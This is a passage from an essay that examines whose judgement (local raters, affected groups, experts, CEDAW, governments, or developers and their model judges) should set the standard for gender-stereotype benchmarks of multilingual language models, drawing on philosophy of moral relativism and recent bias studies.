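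Premise 4 is true. *MBBQ* (2024), which presents a benchmark for comparing models across languages, notes that speakers of at least 150 languages use these models. The conclusion doesn't strictly need this premise, which only explains why the conclusion matters. A company that uses a model to sort job applications in Ohio, for example, doesn't need ratings that are informative about Korea.

### Objections on behalf of a single pool

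For some purposes, it is enough to test models on the stereotypes that cultures share. *MBBQ* uses only stereotypes common across its languages, to test whether a model behaves differently when only the language changes. Most models did. Where bias scores differed significantly, models were generally most biased in Spanish and least biased in English or Turkish. That result would have been impossible to interpret if each language had its own set of stereotypes.

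However, ratings from one country can't show which stereotypes belong to the core. That requires asking people in other countries, and the standard then no longer rests on a single pool of raters. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), which introduced the benchmark that *EuroGEST* later extended, says that its stereotypes reflect mainly European culture and advises reviewing and editing them before testing languages from outside that culture.

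Raters may also know about other societies. An American who grew up in Lagos could tell researchers a good deal about Nigerian stereotypes. But under a threshold of five votes out of ten, two such raters can't get an item labelled unless at least three others agree with them. The answers of Jha and colleagues' raters in North America also suggest that living abroad changes which stereotypes people hear. Raters who grew up in Nigeria are still useful if the form asks them about Nigeria and the researchers analyse their answers separately, but this again amounts to using a second pool.

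Bolukbasi and colleagues defended a uniform pool of raters because it gives repeatable results, and *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case at more length. The researchers had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a job or an income level, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. They found 1,580 associations that occurred more often than chance would explain, and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each one reinforces a harmful stereotype. The researchers chose a single country deliberately, arguing that raters from around the world would have produced polarised ratings that dilute the signal, whereas a uniform panel gives a consistent reference point.

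For comparing 23 models with one another, this is a reasonable choice, since every model faces the same judges. But if people in two countries really do judge an association differently, their disagreement is part of what a multilingual study should find out, and leaving one country out only hides it. The gain in consistency may also be small. When Davani and colleagues had people in 21 countries rate offensive comments, countries and regions together accounted for 3.6% of the variation in the ratings. If the total variance is 100, then

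$$100=\underbrace{96.4}_{\text{within countries}}+\underbrace{3.6}_{\text{between countries}},$$

and a panel from one country would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{96.4}\approx 9.8$ instead of 10. Ratings of stereotypes may vary more between countries than ratings of offensiveness do, but in that case a single panel would also miss more.

Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that British raters will fail to recognise some stereotypes from elsewhere, and therefore describe their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds. But British raters could also mark an association as harmful that people in Ukraine or India would find innocent, so the count for a particular language could also be too high.

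The last objection is that if models learn mostly from American text, American raters may be the right people to judge what they have learned, wherever the models are used. The evidence that the text is mostly American is suggestive but indirect. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), English made up 42% of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and Russian came second at 6%. No data exist on which countries the texts come from. For a filtered version called C4, an estimated 51.3% of the content was hosted on servers in the United States, followed by India at 3.4%. But a newspaper in Nairobi can rent a server in Virginia, so server locations don't show who wrote the pages.

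In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six large collections of training text. American spellings made up between 73% (in Wikipedia) and 87% (in a collection of books) of the total, and American vocabulary between 61% and 75%. American forms were also the majority in each of 21 public datasets that developers use to train models further on good and bad answers, at 76% overall. This is strong evidence about English usage but weaker evidence about stereotypes, because a Filipino who writes "color" isn't necessarily passing on American beliefs about women.

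Even if a model were trained entirely on American text, American raters could not say whether readers in Korea would recognise its associations. They could help explain where those associations come from, but a benchmark labelled for use in Korea is meant to reflect how readers there see them.

Models also seem to draw on different associations in different languages. In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, roughly half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Associations overlapped most among French, Italian and Dutch, and the researchers conclude that models adopt the cultural frame of the prompt's language. In an older study, *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023), models trained only on English showed the strongest bias on translated test data, and Turkish models showed the least. The test may suit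 English text best, though poor translation could produce the same result. American raters may therefore be better suited to judging what a model writes in English than what it writes in Hindi.

Although the four objections weaken the conclusion, none of them shows that a single pool of raters can measure stereotypes everywhere. One country's ratings can be informative about another country's stereotypes, but they can't establish what those stereotypes are until somebody has checked the ratings there.

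### Why disagreement is not yet relativism

Bias is always relative to a reference point, but that point need not be set by a particular society. A model's distance from equal treatment, for example, is the same in every country. Bias varies with local opinion only if the researcher chooses a local baseline.

People who draw this conclusion usually mean more than that. They mean that whether anything is *wrong* with an output depends on the society. To get there, the argument needs another premise:

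6. Whether an output is wrong depends only on the beliefs of the society where people read it.

Premises 1 to 4 are about what people believe and where they use models, but premise 6 is about what makes something wrong, which no survey of beliefs can establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) distinguishes two views. Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical moral relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group. Philosophers generally agree that the second doesn't follow directly from the first, since some of the people who disagree may be mistaken.

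Most of the cross-cultural evidence on stereotypes doesn't establish the first claim. French and Brazilian adults gave different answers about whether cooks are men or women, but that isn't a disagreement about how anyone should treat cooks. Surveys on what women and men *should* be like come closer, but differences there may not come from different values either. The relativist philosopher David Wong grants in *Descriptive relativism* (1998) that societies may share a value but act on it differently because their conditions differ. Suppose that Indians and Americans both object to stories that keep women in junior posts. Americans might then object to a story in which every secretary is a woman, while Indians who take "secretary" to mean a senior civil servant might welcome it. Relativists reply that this can't explain some disputes, such as those over eating animals or the moral status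 of a foetus.

The best-known argument from moral disagreement to a conclusion about morality itself is the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he starts from the observation that moral views vary enormously and that moral disputes are unusually hard to resolve. He then compares two explanations. One is that there are objective moral facts, which some cultures perceive much better than others. The other is that moral views simply reflect different ways of life. For example, in a passage quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he suggests that living monogamously leads people to approve of monogamy, and not the other way round. If so, we don't need moral facts to explain people's moral views.

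Eagly's social role theory similarly explains gender stereotypes by the work that people see women and men do. But the comparison exposes a gap in Mackie's argument, because a belief can reflect a way of life and still be correct. The way American offices are organised leads Americans to believe that most secretaries are women, and the belief is true. A defender of Mackie could answer that we can count secretaries but have nothing comparable to count in a dispute about marriage. That may be right, but then the argument depends mainly on the absence of anything to count, and the variety of opinions adds little. Other critics argue that the disagreement is less deep than it seems, because people who argue about particular rules often share more basic principles.

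Mackie's argument would not support premise 6 even if it succeeded. He concluded that ordinary moral judgements are all in error because they include a claim to an objective authority that nothing has. That applies to a local majority's judgements as much as to an American rater's. He also writes, in an extract in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, that views about the status of values are completely independent of views about what to do, so a person can hold strong moral opinions while believing that they are only attitudes. Someone who accepts Mackie's theory can therefore still campaign against sexist chatbots in any country.

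### Two relativists and a critic

Premise 6 needs a theory on which societies determine what is right for them, such as Gilbert Harman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argued that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have a motivating reason to do it, and that they are likely to have one only if they have implicitly entered into an agreement with others. Such judgements are then valid only among the parties to the agreement. The entry objects that if a few members of a society held most of the power when the agreement took shape, it may have been prudent for the others to accept it, but it is unclear why it should bind them morally. Expectations of women have often developed under this kind of unequal power.

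It is also hard to say whose standards a relativist should apply when an American company's model writes a story in Hindi. The entry distinguishes judging by the standards of the person making the judgement from judging by those of the person being judged. An Indian reader who judges the company by Indian standards is doing the first. To do the second, the reader would apply the standards of the company's developers, who may live in San Francisco. So a relativist must first decide whose society counts, and need not accept the local baseline either.

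Wong's relativism is more demanding. In *Moral relativism* (1998) he defines metaethical relativism as the doctrine that no single morality is true or most justified. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that a morality has to promote both cooperation and individual flourishing, and that a society's acceptance isn't enough to make it true. Several moralities can meet these conditions, for example by giving different weight to family duty and individual rights. Two societies might therefore disagree about how often stories should show daughters caring for their parents without either being mistaken. But a norm that prevented women from flourishing could fail Wong's test even if everybody in a society approved of it, and a survey of their approval wouldn't reveal that.

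Surveys are similarly limited even under simpler versions of relativism. The entry notes that what is true relative to a society's moral code could depend on what people *think* the code requires or on what its basic standards actually imply. On the second reading, most people in a society can be wrong about their own morality. For example, a society committed to judging job applicants by merit may already have reason to object to a hiring program that marks down women, even if its members haven't noticed.

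Michele Moody-Adams disputes the idea of separate societies on which this approach depends. According to Feleppa's (2000) review of her book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, she argues that relativists wrongly treat cultures as internally uniform and sealed off from one another. She says anthropologists often generalised from a few informants and treated some groups' views as authoritative while neglecting those of subordinate groups. She also holds that people can disagree about morality only if they already agree on a good deal, because otherwise they would not be talking about the same thing.

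Her point about informants applies to raters. Three graduates who label comments for Nigeria are in much the same position as the village elder who once spoke for a whole people. In the 62-country survey of expectations, most of the variation was within countries, not between them. This variation makes "the beliefs of the society" in premise 6 much harder to identify. It doesn't prove that there are objective moral truths, and disagreement within countries could even increase total moral disagreement.

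The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes the most familiar complaint against relativists, that sexist practices would be right by the values of a sexist culture and nobody would have grounds to object. Most relativists reply that criticism doesn't need a foundation outside every culture. An American relativist can condemn a Hindi story by American standards, and an Indian relativist can condemn it by standards that many Indians share. This reply is fair, but it also allows outsiders to criticise a model's output, which people who appeal to relativism in this debate often want to prevent.

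Researchers can report people's opinions and then, without meaning to, treat them as the correct answers. Le Jeune and colleagues write that the ratings from their British panel are not an "absolute moral judgment" but one reference point among several. When they had the models rate the same associations, the models' ratings of harm on gender were 0.12 points higher than the panel's on a five-point scale. The researchers say that the models overestimate harm, which makes sense only if the panel was right.

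### Three hard cases

Some stereotypes are hard to find because people take them for fact. Imagine a society where everyone believes that women can't manage money. Local raters would say this isn't a stereotype, because they think it is true. In *Nguyen v. INS*, Justice Kennedy reasoned the same way about mothers' bonds with their children. Researchers can solve this measurement problem by asking raters what people in their society believe about women and money. The raters will report the belief, and researchers can record it as a stereotype without needing them to call it one.

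The moral problem remains, because a model that repeats the belief would score as unbiased against a local baseline. Moody-Adams thinks that people who benefit from an unjust practice often choose not to know what is wrong with it, which she calls affected ignorance. Benson (2001), in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that this is too harsh in some cases, because oppressive practices hide the evidence against them. His example is a slave in ancient Greece who grew up seeing slavery as a fact of nature and cannot think of it as an institution people could change. Similarly, women who have never been allowed to handle money may have little evidence that they could. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017), which counts "1950s sexists" among its examples, argues that people can be to blame for ignorance even if nearly everyone around them shares it.

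This dispute is about blame. Both sides assume that slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it, an assumption that contradicts premise 6. Benson's example is also a problem for anyone who relies on the testimony of the people a stereotype harms, since they may not recognise the harm themselves.

The second case is a stereotype that a model brings into a society that lacked it. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that stereotypes in one language can influence a model's output in others. How often this happens is unclear. The review of the field in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that stereotyped behaviour varies by language and follows no single pattern. One possible example is the association of administrative work with women, which Le Jeune and colleagues found in all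 ten of their languages, including Hindi. The Indians surveyed by Kazemi and colleagues associated secretaries with men. But "administrative support" and "secretary" are different categories, and "secretary" is ambiguous in India, so this may not be an imported stereotype.

Local raters will correctly report that a stereotype imported from the United States doesn't exist in their society, and a benchmark built on their answers will leave it out. American raters would recognise it at once. Researchers can therefore use ratings from the society a stereotype comes from to decide what to look for, even though those ratings don't measure a local stereotype.

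A local baseline does register the problem at first, because the model's output differs from what people believe. But suppose the model changes their minds. If its stories make 80% of secretaries women, people initially guess 50%, and their guesses move a tenth of the way towards the model each year, the gap after $t$ years is

$$30\times 0.9^{t}\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The model's measured bias falls from 30 points to about 10 in ten years. The figures are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. The model looks less biased over time because people have learned the stereotype from it. If local belief alone determined how wrong the output was, the output would also become less wrong as it influenced more people, which is hard to accept.

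In the third case, a society is split in half, and the result depends on whether the split is over belief or awareness. If everybody knows a stereotype and half of them believe it, all raters will say yes when asked whether they know it. If only half have heard of it, ten randomly chosen raters will reach a threshold of five votes with a probability of 0.62 and a threshold of six with a probability of 0.38. Adding raters doesn't solve this, because even with a thousand, the chance of getting at least 500 votes is about 0.51. A yes-or-no label can't show that half the society knows the stereotype. A median can also hide a split. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. If four raters give an association a 5 and four give it a 1, the median is 3, and the study would class it as benign.

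If the two halves instead disagree about whether an output is wrong, Premise 6 gives either no answer or two. Dividing the society in two does not solve the problem, because people belong to a religion, a region, a class and a sex at once, and these groups may have opposite values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing the relevant group is itself a morally significant question. A relativist has to make that choice before any survey can begin, and a lone dissenter inside the chosen group may still be right.

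### Counting every unequal association

A tempting way out is to stop asking about stereotypes and count every unequal association as bias. This needs no raters and gives the same result in every country. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind. Take a set $N$ of $n$ neutral words, and let $a_i$ be the cosine between the $i$-th word and the embedding's gender direction, ignoring any minus sign. It shows how far the word leans towards either sex. The measure of bias is then

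$$\frac{a_1^{\,c}+a_2^{\,c}+\dots+a_n^{\,c}}{n}.$$

The number $c$ sets the strictness. With $c=1$, a slight leaning counts slightly, while with $c=0$, any leaning counts as 1. For 327 occupations and $c=1$, the result was 0.08.

The formula doesn't use raters, but someone has to choose the words in $N$. Suppose that "nurse" leans by 0.3, "carpenter" by 0.2, "geologist" by 0 and "housewife" by 0.5. With all four words in $N$, the bias is 0.25. Leaving out "housewife", which the 2016 word list treated as female by definition, lowers the bias by a third, to 0.17. Bolukbasi and colleagues are open about this choice, describing $N$ as the words that "should be gender-neutral for the application in question". Someone therefore has to judge what the application requires and which words should be neutral in it.

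Including every word would avoid having to choose which ones to test, but it would count "mother" and "king" as biased. Leaving out only the words that have a sex by definition brings back disputes over whether words like "rabbi" qualify. In Spanish, the grammar is already a problem, because an engineer is either an *ingeniero* or an *ingeniera*. *From Language to Country to Valence* left both the pronoun and the job title blank and had models choose between the complete male and female pairs. This removes the grammatical clue, but someone still has to decide that a model should choose the two equally often.

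That test also depends on raters in a way that is easy to miss. Its score ignores which way a model leans, but raters decided which items to include. On English gender items, the models' average score was 0.29 for negative stereotypes and 0.20 for positive ones. The researcher cautions that such scores measure how lopsided the choices are, not social harm.

Most lopsided associations may not be harmful. The British panel rated as harmful only 15% of the associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found in the models' stories. Many of the others were ordinary facts, such as the link between being old and being retired. If every inequality counts as bias, all of these associations are biased, and a developer who removed them would get stories in which people in their nineties have jobs unrealistically often.

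The cut-off for inequality is a choice as well. Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association only if it at least doubled the frequency of an attribute:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{administrative job})}{P(\text{woman})}\ge 2.$$

If 40% of all the characters are women, the association counts only if at least 80% of the administrative workers are women. If 55% of the characters are women, the association can never count, because even a model that made every administrative worker a woman would reach a ratio of only $1/0.55\approx 1.8$, below the required 2. A rule that works for rare attributes can therefore miss an extreme association with a common one.

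## Whose judgement should be the standard?

Even a formula that counts every unequal association needs a person to choose its words and its cut-off. To find out which stereotypes people in a society know, it makes obvious sense to ask the people who live there. It is harder to say who should decide which outputs a model should avoid. That could be a sample of the public, the people a stereotype is about, trained experts, the drafters of international law, a government, or the company that made the model.

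A hypothetical chatbot writes family stories in many languages, and whenever an elderly parent falls ill, it is always a daughter, never a son, who gives up a job to help. Kazemi and colleagues found that people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States all associate care of the elderly with women, so the stories match local beliefs in all four countries. The dispute is over whether the stories are acceptable.

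### The public in the country of use

A company could show the stories to a representative sample of adults in each country and ask what they think. These adults will read the stories, and they know things about family life there that an outsider would miss. A sample also gives everyone's judgement the same weight, whereas a research team that relies on its own judgement gives all the weight to a few people nobody chose. The cost is manageable. *KoBBQ*, a Korean study, collected 100 answers to each question, although it asked which stereotypes Koreans know, not which outputs they would accept.

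But people may come to accept unfair limits because they have never known anything else. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there did the heavy carrying for less pay than men and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was just how things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a poor part of Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about nutrition. A satisfaction survey would have recorded few complaints in either place. Nussbaum concludes that what people want can't be the final test of justice, and proposes a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health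 and having some control over their surroundings.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that people who defend special rights for minority cultures tend to overlook inequality inside those cultures, much of which happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. Older women often help to enforce the rules they grew up with, so Okin wanted young women in particular to have a say when a state negotiates with a minority group. In the invented case, a sample might approve of the stories mainly because most respondents have never seen a son nurse his father.

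This objection is powerful, but researchers can also use it to ignore anyone who disagrees with them. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that adaptive preferences exist but defines them more narrowly, as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed under bad conditions, and that she would probably give up under better ones. Khader denies that people who have them are generally incapable of thinking for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may believe she deserves less, or she may just want to avoid a fight. An outsider can't tell which without talking to her, so Khader wants development workers to deliberate with the people concerned before concluding that a preference is adaptive.

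Uma Narayan, a philosopher who grew up in India, is more suspicious of this diagnosis. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002) she discusses women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in partial seclusion and veil outside the home. The women knew that this restricted their movement and education, but they also valued the standing it gave them, and some bent the rules when they could. Narayan objects to treating them as dupes. In her view, they made their own choice among poor options, as many Western women do when they follow uncomfortable fashions.

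Elsewhere Narayan warns against treating a culture as having one voice. A society's supposedly traditional view is often the view of its more powerful members, and leaders tend to apply the label selectively. They adopt new technology without complaint but denounce changes in women's roles as Westernisation. Her warning applies equally to an outsider who dismisses every Indian answer as adapted and to a local spokesman who announces what Indians think. A survey is better than a spokesman, but a headline such as "71% of Indians find the stories acceptable" would make the same mistake to a lesser degree.

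These replies suggest improving surveys more than abandoning them. Researchers could ask respondents why they accept a story and whether they would want their own daughter to live like the woman in it, then report the answers separately by sex, age and region. They would still have to decide what to do if most people say the story is fine but most daughters say they would rather not live like the woman in it.

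### What American crowdworkers set aside

Nussbaum and Okin drew many of their examples from poorer countries or from minorities in rich ones, but accepting a stereotype because it is familiar is just as common among majorities in rich countries. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play invented characters who chose between two actions in everyday situations. Each group had 20 characters, and the groups differed by race, political ideology or gender identity (male, female or non-binary). The researchers searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, and kept 506.

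They then showed 306 of these cases, two at a time, to 500 American adults recruited online, who picked the one that more deserved a review for AI bias. From the 8,010 choices the researchers calculated a priority $\beta$ for every case, using a standard model for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{case } i \text{ chosen over case } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Two cases with equal priority each win half the time, and a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time.

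Participants gave gender identity cases lower priority than cases about race or politics. One case, in which every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. Gender cases with a larger gap between groups didn't rank noticeably higher.

Some participants' written explanations suggest a reason. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their comments on race cases but in only 7% of those on gender. Some judged the cases by whether the behaviour seemed realistic. In one case, which unusually ranked 29th, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought that it "definitely fits". In another case, male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did.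 Someone flagged this output for departing from a stereotype, complaining that the numbers looked wrong because women pay more attention to children.

Only 13 of the 451 usable explanations endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype. Participants may have given a case low priority without thinking it harmless, because they had to choose one of each pair, and a name tag matters less than a child's fever. Alexander and colleagues say that their results don't establish why gender ranked last. Participants also disagreed often. On pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, two people chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Even so, 70 cases had clearly high or low priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices.

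If a company reviews only the top 50 cases on such a list, it will see few of those about gender. Alexander and colleagues recommend using crowd rankings to guide an investigation, not to decide what is harmful. They also want auditors to keep dissenting comments and recruit people from the groups that the cases portray.

### The people the stereotype is about

Women pay most of the price if readers come to expect daughters to leave their jobs, and they have more occasion than men to notice the expectation. In a general sample they can also lose the vote. Suppose that 60% of women and 20% of men object to the daughter stories. In a sample that is half women,

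$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 20\%=40\%,$$

so the stories pass, although most of the people they concern object to them.

It is harder to say whom the stories concern. A story in which sons never help is also about sons, and some men might resent it. Daughters-in-law, who do much of this work in many families, don't appear in it. Women also disagree with one another. In the 62-country survey of expectations, women reported stricter traditional expectations than men did. If adaptive preferences are a problem anywhere, they are a problem here, because the people who have adapted to a limit are the ones who live under it. Puddifoot's doubt about relying on testimony also applies.

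Giving women's objections a more modest role avoids some of these problems. They could trigger a review without deciding its result. An unfounded objection would then take up only an hour of somebody's time, though a lack of objections would prove little. It could also help to ask, as Alexander and colleagues suggest, whether people would want a program to make decisions for *them* based on the group they belong to. A woman who finds the daughter stories realistic may still not want a careers chatbot to assume that she will stop working when her father falls ill.

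Someone must still decide how many objections trigger a review, and reach the women concerned. An invitation and a training video are not enough to reach them, as the failed rating task with rural women in Uttar Pradesh showed.

### Trained experts

Experts on gender can recognise a stereotype that everyone around them takes for fact and explain what is wrong with it. They are also consistent. The raters in India who followed Koch and colleagues' written guidelines agreed with one another far more closely than the general public could be expected to.

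But the guidelines had already defined what counts as harmful, which is the hard part. When raters are trained, whoever writes the training makes that decision. Gender experts are mostly university graduates, and many learned their subject from the same English-language books, so a panel with members from ten countries may be less varied than it looks. These experts are not elected, and readers who disagree with them have no obvious way to appeal.

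The best defence of using experts is that they give reasons other people can check. If the experts argue that the daughter stories make employers expect women to quit, an economist can look for evidence. A vote of 60 to 40 gives the economist no such claim to test. This defence only works if the experts publish their guidelines and disagreements, and if the dispute is about consequences. Two experts who agree on every consequence may still disagree about how much family duty should matter relative to a career, and expertise in gender doesn't obviously qualify anyone to settle that for a whole country.

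### The UN convention on discrimination against women

International law offers a standard that governments from very different cultures have signed. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) came into force in 1981. *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) counts 189 states as parties, more than for all but two other human rights treaties.

Article 5(a) requires states to take all appropriate measures to change "social and cultural patterns of conduct". The aim is to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the idea that either sex is inferior or superior, or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Article 5(b) adds that family education should treat raising children as the common responsibility of women and men. Most human rights provisions restrict what a state may do to people, so it is unusual for a treaty to require states to help change what people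 think and do.

Under the convention, therefore, local acceptance does not settle the matter. If everyone in a country believes that daughters should give up their jobs for their parents, a survey will find agreement, but under Article 5 the state should still work to change that belief. An article on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, *Women are mothers as the worst stereotype of all*, notes that some feminists regard the assumption that women are responsible for motherhood and care as the worst stereotype, while many governments are encouraging women to return to traditional roles.

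The convention is also harder to dismiss as a foreign imposition, since the states accepted it themselves, some with exceptions called reservations. Niger declared that it could not apply Article 5 immediately, because customs change only with time and an act of authority can't abolish them. Malaysia entered a reservation to Article 5(a) and withdrew it in 2010. India declared that it would apply the article in keeping with its policy of not interfering in the personal affairs of any community without that community's "initiative and consent". Narayan's warning applies to this wording, because the daughters may not be the ones who give the community's consent. The United States, whose raters supplied so many of the benchmarks, signed the convention in 1980 but has never ratified it.

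A committee of independent experts monitors the convention and issues general recommendations on how to interpret it. These carry weight but are not binding in the way the treaty is. According to Ortego's *CEDAW, Gender, and Digital Governance in ASEAN* (2026), the committee adopted General Recommendation No. 41, on gender stereotypes, in October 2026. It had consulted widely beforehand. UN Women's *Five Asian solutions for new global guidance on dismantling gender stereotypes* (2026) describes a meeting in Bangkok in April for experts from across Asia, and its *Caribbean feminist and academic leaders shape global standards* (2026) describes an online meeting for the Caribbean the same month. The CEDAW Committee's draft, *CEDAW recommendation No.41 on gender stereotypes*, listed the rapid rise of artificial intelligence among the new challenges. Ortego argues that the committee is quietly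 gaining influence over how digital economies are governed.

People still disagree about what the agreed text means. In its *Submission to CEDAW Committee on CEDAW GR 41 Gender Stereotypes* (2024), the campaign group Women's Declaration International called on the committee to replace the term "gender stereotypes" with "sex stereotypes", which the group says is the convention's own language. IWRAW Asia Pacific, in its *CEDAW Submission* (2026), written with women's groups from several countries, instead raised concerns about how much discretion the draft left to states. Ortego thinks the committee has confronted the backlash against women's rights but has echoed the language of that backlash in parts of its own practice.

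The larger difficulty for anyone scoring a model is that Article 5 is very general. It binds states, so it affects a software company only through the laws and policies that states adopt. It also doesn't specify whether one story about a devoted daughter reinforces a stereotyped role, or how many such stories it takes. A novel that shows a daughter trapped by her family's expectations might do more to counter the stereotype than ten stories about helpful sons. The convention can still shift the burden of argument. A developer who defends the daughter stories needs to do more than point to local custom, because the states agreed to change such customs.

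### A government's order

Governments have two advantages over an international committee: voters can remove them, and companies have to obey them. A government buying software for its own offices can also specify what it wants, as any customer can.

In July 2025 President Trump issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), the order requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

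The order is in force, and agencies are still working out how to apply it. The White House budget office then issued a memo on "unbiased AI principles". On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates. The covering memo describes compliance as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the language to its own purchases. According to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, the agency that handles much federal purchasing also wants to write the principles into its contracts. Suppliers would have to accept government tests and show that their systems comply, or risk losing the contract. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, objected that the draft's standards were vague. It pointed out that language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked that suppliers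 instead be required to make commercially reasonable efforts.

The complaint about vagueness is understandable, because "neutral", like "unbiased", doesn't specify a standard. Stories about American secretaries cannot both represent the sexes equally and match the employment figures. The order lists the manipulation of how races and sexes appear in a model's outputs among the faults of DEI, which suggests that its drafters would be wary of stories that make half the secretaries men. But training already shapes every output, so whether an adjustment counts as manipulation depends on what the output would otherwise have been and whether that was accurate. The order gives a usable standard for factual questions, which is the statistics, but very little guidance for the daughter stories, which state no facts.

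A government's idea of neutrality can also change at the next election, and governments disagree with one another. In March 2026, the United States cast the only vote against a UN document on women's rights, as Cullinan reports in *Only US Votes Against Women's Rights Document At UN Commission*. If a company builds one model for worldwide use and adjusts it to win American federal contracts, readers in Kenya may get a standard their own government had no part in choosing.

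Defenders of the order can answer that it covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company may sell a different model to everyone else. They can also point to the exception for judgements that the user can see, which may be the most useful part of the order for this problem. If a developer decides that its stories will show sons and daughters helping equally often, a government could require it to say so without choosing the percentage itself.

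### The developer, and the models that developers use as judges

Developers can't avoid judging, because they select the training text and the examples of good and bad answers. Even a company that changes nothing has decided to leave the daughter stories as they are. Developers can test a model before anyone uses it and correct it within weeks, while a UN committee needed more than four years for one recommendation.

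Model developers also have the most obvious conflict of interest. Even an honest company can write a test that its own models pass, because it may test only what its staff think of. Publishing the test helps if outsiders can run it and add to it. An outside test helps less if readers can't find out which models failed. For example, *Pluralis*, a benchmark that Google DeepMind and Microsoft researchers worked on with universities and public bodies in Asia, doesn't name the three models it tested, in line with its publisher's rules.

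Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model score the output of another, and they can use those scores in the next round of training. Researchers usually check that such a judge agrees with people before relying on it. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked which people it agrees with. They produced 626 images of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture, and had five American and five mainland Chinese raters judge each on a scale from 1 to 5. One question depended on whether raters thought convenience-store food was any good, which Americans tend to doubt and Chinese people tend not to.

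Raters agreed well within each group, at 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the two groups did not agree with each other (the correlation was −0.12). Six models, three from each country, then rated the same images. The table shows how far the models' ratings were, on average, from each group's.

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
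| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

On Chinese images, the judgements of all six models were closer to those of the Chinese raters, even for the models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models were slightly closer to the American raters on American images.

Much of this comes from the models' tendency to avoid low scores. They gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases. Suppose that Americans rate an image 1.5, Chinese raters give it 3.5, and a model that avoids low scores gives it 3. The model appears to agree more with the Chinese raters, although it might have given a 3 to almost anything. Lee and colleagues had chosen many of the items because the two groups disagreed on them, and the Chinese raters gave most of those items higher scores than the Americans did. With a different set of items, the same tendency could have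 put the models closer to the Americans.

Generosity doesn't fully explain the models' lean towards the Chinese view. When the researchers told the models to answer as an American would, five of the six still stayed closer to the Chinese view of the Chinese images. Showing the models five examples with human ratings made the lean slightly stronger, and whether those ratings came from Americans or Chinese people made little difference.

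The study has only ten human raters and doesn't cover gender. An earlier study of hateful memes, by Bui and colleagues (2025), found the opposite lean. It used raters from five countries, and models agreed most closely with those from the United States. So nobody can assume that a model's judgements will match those of American or Chinese raters, or that they will be neutral. Before using a model to score the daughter stories, a developer would have to compare its scores on similar stories with those of people in each country, which would still require the human raters the model was supposed to replace.

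### Keeping several standards

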